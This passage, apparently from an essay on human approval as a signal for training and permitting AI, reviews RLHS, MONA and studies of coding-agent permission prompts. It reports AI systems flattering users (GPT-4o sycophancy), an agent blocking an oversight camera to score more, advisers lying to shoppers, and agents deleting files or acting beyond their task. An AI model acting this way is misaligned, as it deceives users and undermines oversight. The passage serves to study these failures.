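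The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI initially judged that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

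User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial could not have been a good check on the training. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them and score better in a trial that measures those clicks. The testers' doubts were valuable partly because they came from a different kind of judgement.

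A thumbs-up is also harder to interpret than the judgements in Wen and colleagues' study, because nobody asks the user what she is approving. Suppose a woman shows ChatGPT her business plan and gives its enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up. If she believes the reply is an honest assessment, she has approved honesty, but the model has learned to flatter. She may instead know that it is flattery and enjoy it, and then she would give the same thumbs-up without having made a mistake. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which could cover both cases. In its later account, the company accepted that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

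### Ratings after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating after the person knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). After a user talks to an AI adviser and makes a decision, a separate *world model* simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing that result.

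The method depends on a distinction between two ways of estimating what the advice is worth. Let *s* be a possible state of the world after the conversation, and U(s) the expected value to the user of what she will go on to do if *s* is the true state. The *foresight value* uses the probabilities b(s) that the user herself believes after the conversation:

foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s).

The *hindsight value* uses the world model's probabilities p(s) instead:

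hindsight value = Σ p(s) U(s).

The adviser can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The adviser falsely says that a certain set has 8K resolution, which leaves her 90 per cent sure, so she buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model gives the set only a 10 per cent chance of being suitable, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest adviser who talked her out of the purchase would score 0 on both measures. Training therefore favours the lie if it uses foresight values and honesty if it uses hindsight values.

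Liang and colleagues tested the trained advisers on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios like this one. Participants asked an adviser about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
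|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings of the two advisers were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either one. Liang and colleagues found that the first ratings correlated with the true value of participants' decisions for the adviser trained on hindsight, but they found no significant correlation for the other adviser.

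Before asking for approval, hindsight simulation brings the evaluator's beliefs closer to what happened, which makes the actual-world reading safer. This should work better than asking evaluators to confirm their earlier choices, since the annotators in Wu's experiment often defended choices they had never made. Hindsight simulation is a practical form of the corrected-approval test and has the same weakness, because the result depends on which facts the evaluator learns. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so if the adviser had wrongly discouraged a shopper from buying a suitable television, the shopper's second rating could not reflect the mistake.

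The simulation can also be wrong or stop too soon, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple one may not capture complicated, long-term consequences. People tested the finished advisers, but the ratings used in training came from another language model playing the part of a person, so the study doesn't show how well real evaluators would respond to simulated outcomes during training.

### Approving each step in advance

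Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind take nearly the opposite approach in *MONA*. They propose that an overseer should judge each step by how useful she expects it to be, without seeing how it turns out. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its next step, but that reward includes the approval of the overseer, who looks further ahead.

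In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses actions that increase

reward now + expected later rewards.

Under MONA it chooses actions that increase

reward now + overseer's approval of this step.

One of their experiments closely resembles the robot hand. An agent moves around a small grid containing two boxes and a hole, and its designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. An agent trained in the ordinary way to plan far enough ahead blocks the camera with a box, then pushes both into the hole.

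With invented numbers, suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 15. The agent earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points on the first and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 on the second. Blocking the camera earns nothing in itself, but it lets the agent earn more points later. Under MONA, those later points don't count towards the decision to block the camera, so the agent has a reason to do it only if the overseer approves of that step. If she sees no use in the step, she won't approve of it, even if she doesn't recognise it as cheating.

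The MONA agent learned to push in one box, as intended. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already behaved well, then added random errors. When the errors were large, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but a moderate amount of planning could still work without leading it to block the camera.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good, even if the overseer generally judges well. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, but it proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify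 losing such strategies.

MONA is closest to the process reading, since the overseer approves a way of proceeding and accepts whatever results from it. But her approval of each step still depends on what she believes about it. MONA therefore doesn't prevent single-step mistakes, such as a flattering reply that she takes for an honest one. The agent also has an incentive to make her think that an action will turn out well.

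Hindsight simulation can correct that kind of mistake, but Farquhar and colleagues criticise it for encouraging multi-step plans. If approval depends on outcomes, an agent may learn to influence the outcomes that evaluators see. In another of their experiments, an agent had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. An agent trained with MONA did this when the overseer judged only its steps. When approval depended on the decision that followed, nationality influenced the results again.

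The loan experiment is not a direct test of hindsight simulation, because the agent's own text went straight to the program that made the loan decision, whereas Liang and colleagues can keep the adviser's words out of their world model. The adviser can still influence which outcome the evaluator sees, because the shopper acts on those words. Developers have to decide which mistake is more dangerous for their system. Hindsight seems more useful for a shopping assistant that answers one question at a time, but judging outcomes is riskier for an agent that works alone for days and can alter the records of its work.

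### Approving an agent's actions

People also give approval when an AI agent working on their computer asks for permission to change a file or run a command, as many agents do. This approval takes effect immediately, so a mistaken click can delete someone's work.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten source files and leaked passwords. Among cases with information on whether the user could recover from the harm, 40 per cent involved irreversible damage.

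The user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both. For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run a setup script but show only the script's name. The request looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

These numbers don't measure how often approvals go wrong, because people rarely write public reports about agents that worked as expected. Users were not the main cause of the reported problems. The AI model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, and the software that runs the model and limits what it can do contributed in 218. The agents were often no better informed than the users. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

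Clearer prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

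One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer passed to them. A third group set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Who decided | Extra actions approved when the agent asked | Extra actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 46.1% | 53.9% |
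| The user's rules, then the user | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules ended up with the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. The agent carried out 148 extra actions in this group, and users had clicked to approve 133 of them. Before the task, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle some of these actions. The people who wrote rules later received 56 prompts for extra actions they had said an assistant should "never" take, and they approved 24. They still reported feeling as much in control as the other groups.

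Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask", and nothing real was at stake. Approving an extra action may also be giving a new permission rather than making a mistake. For example, someone who didn't ask for travel insurance may be glad when the agent suggests it. The approvals that contradicted an earlier "never" are more worrying, though some of those users may have changed their minds for good reasons.

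Professionals also approve requests without reading them closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third that they skim them, and a fifth that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee reported having "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

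About three-quarters of them said they check requests more carefully when these involve writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges. They were describing their own habits, so they may pay less attention than they reported. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

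### What a habitual click endorses

If a programmer has clicked "allow" two hundred times this week and clicks it again without reading the request, she might have endorsed the action, the agent, or nothing.

It is hard to say that a programmer who approves a prompt without reading it endorsed the action. Even a user who reads a prompt endorses only what she takes it to describe. If she allows a setup script to run and it deletes her photographs, she permitted the script but never considered the deletion. The parents at Alder Hey had a similar complaint. The programmer who didn't read her prompt has no belief about the action, so the perceived-world reading gives very little basis for saying what she endorsed.

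She probably does believe, more generally, that the agent is doing the job she gave it. Her click can reasonably endorse the agent's work on that job, as the process reading suggests. This is clearest when someone turns the prompts off. She knows she won't see what the agent does, so she bears some of the risk of her conscious ignorance, like the woman who sold the unidentified stone.

That endorsement has limits. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to an entire workspace but asked it to change a single project. It changed others too, which was within its access but outside its task. The comparison with the stone also weakens when checking isn't practical. The seller could have taken her stone to another jeweller, whereas a user may face hundreds of prompts in a session, some of which would tell her little even if she read them. And a user who reads an uninformative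 prompt and thinks she understands it isn't consciously ignorant.

The programmer's click may tell us almost nothing about what she wants. Yan's results give a rough idea of how much an approval can reveal. The people who decided on every action approved 94.1 per cent of the actions their task required and 40.3 per cent of the extra ones. If a request is equally likely to be either kind, their approval raises the chance that the task required it from 50 to 70 per cent. If someone allows everything, their approval leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

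Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't count by themselves as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. Yan suggests that an agent could use such a pattern to propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. The two positions are compatible because the confirmation, rather than the earlier clicks, would authorise the rule. But the user might click through that prompt as well.

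On Dougherty's evidence-based view of permission, a company that knows its users often approve without reading can't rely on a click as permission for unusual or destructive actions. It can more reasonably rely on one for ordinary steps towards the task. By clicking out of habit, the programmer therefore endorses the agent within the limits of her task, but adds little support for any particular action.

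Users could give better approvals if they saw an agent's changes before making them permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps the changes separate until the user accepts or rejects them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them, and in the other 3 the changes remained separate, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, users had to make fewer decisions, and agents succeeded as often as before.

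The user then has a choice like that of the buyer with the altered odometer, and she is approving changes she can inspect. This doesn't work for everything, since a password that an agent has leaked can't be made secret again. Before an agent reads a sensitive file, the system names the file and asks the user for permission. The user also still has to look at the changes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42 per cent said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or faced with too much information.
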